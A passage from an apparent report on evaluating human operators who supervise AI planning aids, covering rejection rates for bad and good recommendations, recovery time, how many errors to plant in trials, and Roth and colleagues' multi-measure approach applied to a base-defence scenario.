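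Evaluators then need two rates. The correct rejection rate is the share of bad recommendations that the operator rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate is the share of good ones that she rejects. Here are two invented operators who each receive 40 recommendations, six of them bad:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected | 0 of 6 (0%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Good recommendations rejected | 0 of 34 (0%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
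| Correct decisions overall | 34 of 40 (85%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

Operator A accepts every plan and has the better overall score. Operator B stops five bad plans but also rejects seven good ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a bad plan does more than 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. When weapons are involved, it could easily do far more. The rate of accepting bad plans would also show whether operators routinely approve an AI planner's advice. The rate of rejecting good plans would show whether they are working by hand where the automation would have served them well, which nobody could establish for the robot crews at Fort Carson.

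Recovery time should run from when the operator could first have detected the error to when she corrects it. Recording when she noticed the error also helps, because slow detection calls for a better display or alarm, while slow correction calls for better controls. Evaluators should also report how many operators never recovered. Griffiths and colleagues' figure of 12.1 seconds, for example, covers only the conflicts that participants resolved.

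The hardest choice is how many errors to plant. At a realistic rate of 5%, an operator would need 200 alerts to see ten errors. Evaluators could raise the rate to 20%, measure routine and failure performance separately, and use the formula above to estimate the net result at 5%. But operators who see an error in one of every five alerts will check more carefully than they would in the field, so the estimate would probably understate how much failures reduce performance.

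The first error after a long reliable stretch is more realistic, but each operator can be surprised only once. After that, the operator will expect errors in both configurations. A panel of twelve could therefore compare first errors only between two groups of six, which would reveal only a very large difference. It makes sense to plant one error late in the first run, report what each person did, and plant more errors in the second run.

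### Several measures and harder scenarios

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) wrote *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making and Situation Awareness* for people testing decision aids for the US Army's next generation of helicopters. They recommend a range of realistic scenarios, including mentally demanding situations and "edge cases", unusual conditions near the limits of what the technology or the person can handle. They also advise evaluators to decide first what they want to learn, then design the study, write scenarios and choose measures.

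Roth and colleagues also recommend combining four kinds of measure: outcomes, the process by which people reached them, participants' own assessments, and physiological signals. The measures should cover making sense of the situation, directing attention, managing workload, planning, and communicating with others. They also want methods for testing several aids together, because aids that work well alone may give a pilot conflicting information.

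One edge case for the base-defence station could combine a real intruder at the northern fence, a false alarm at the southern fence and a quadcopter with a fogged lens. The outcome measure would be whether the guard force reached the intruder in time. The software would log when the operator opened the video and whether she changed the agent's plan. She would rate her workload and her confidence in the plan, and an eye tracker would record where she looked.

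An operator might stop the intruder and rate the station excellent without looking at the quadcopter's video. If that happens, the evaluators should run the scenario again with the intruder somewhere only the quadcopter can see.
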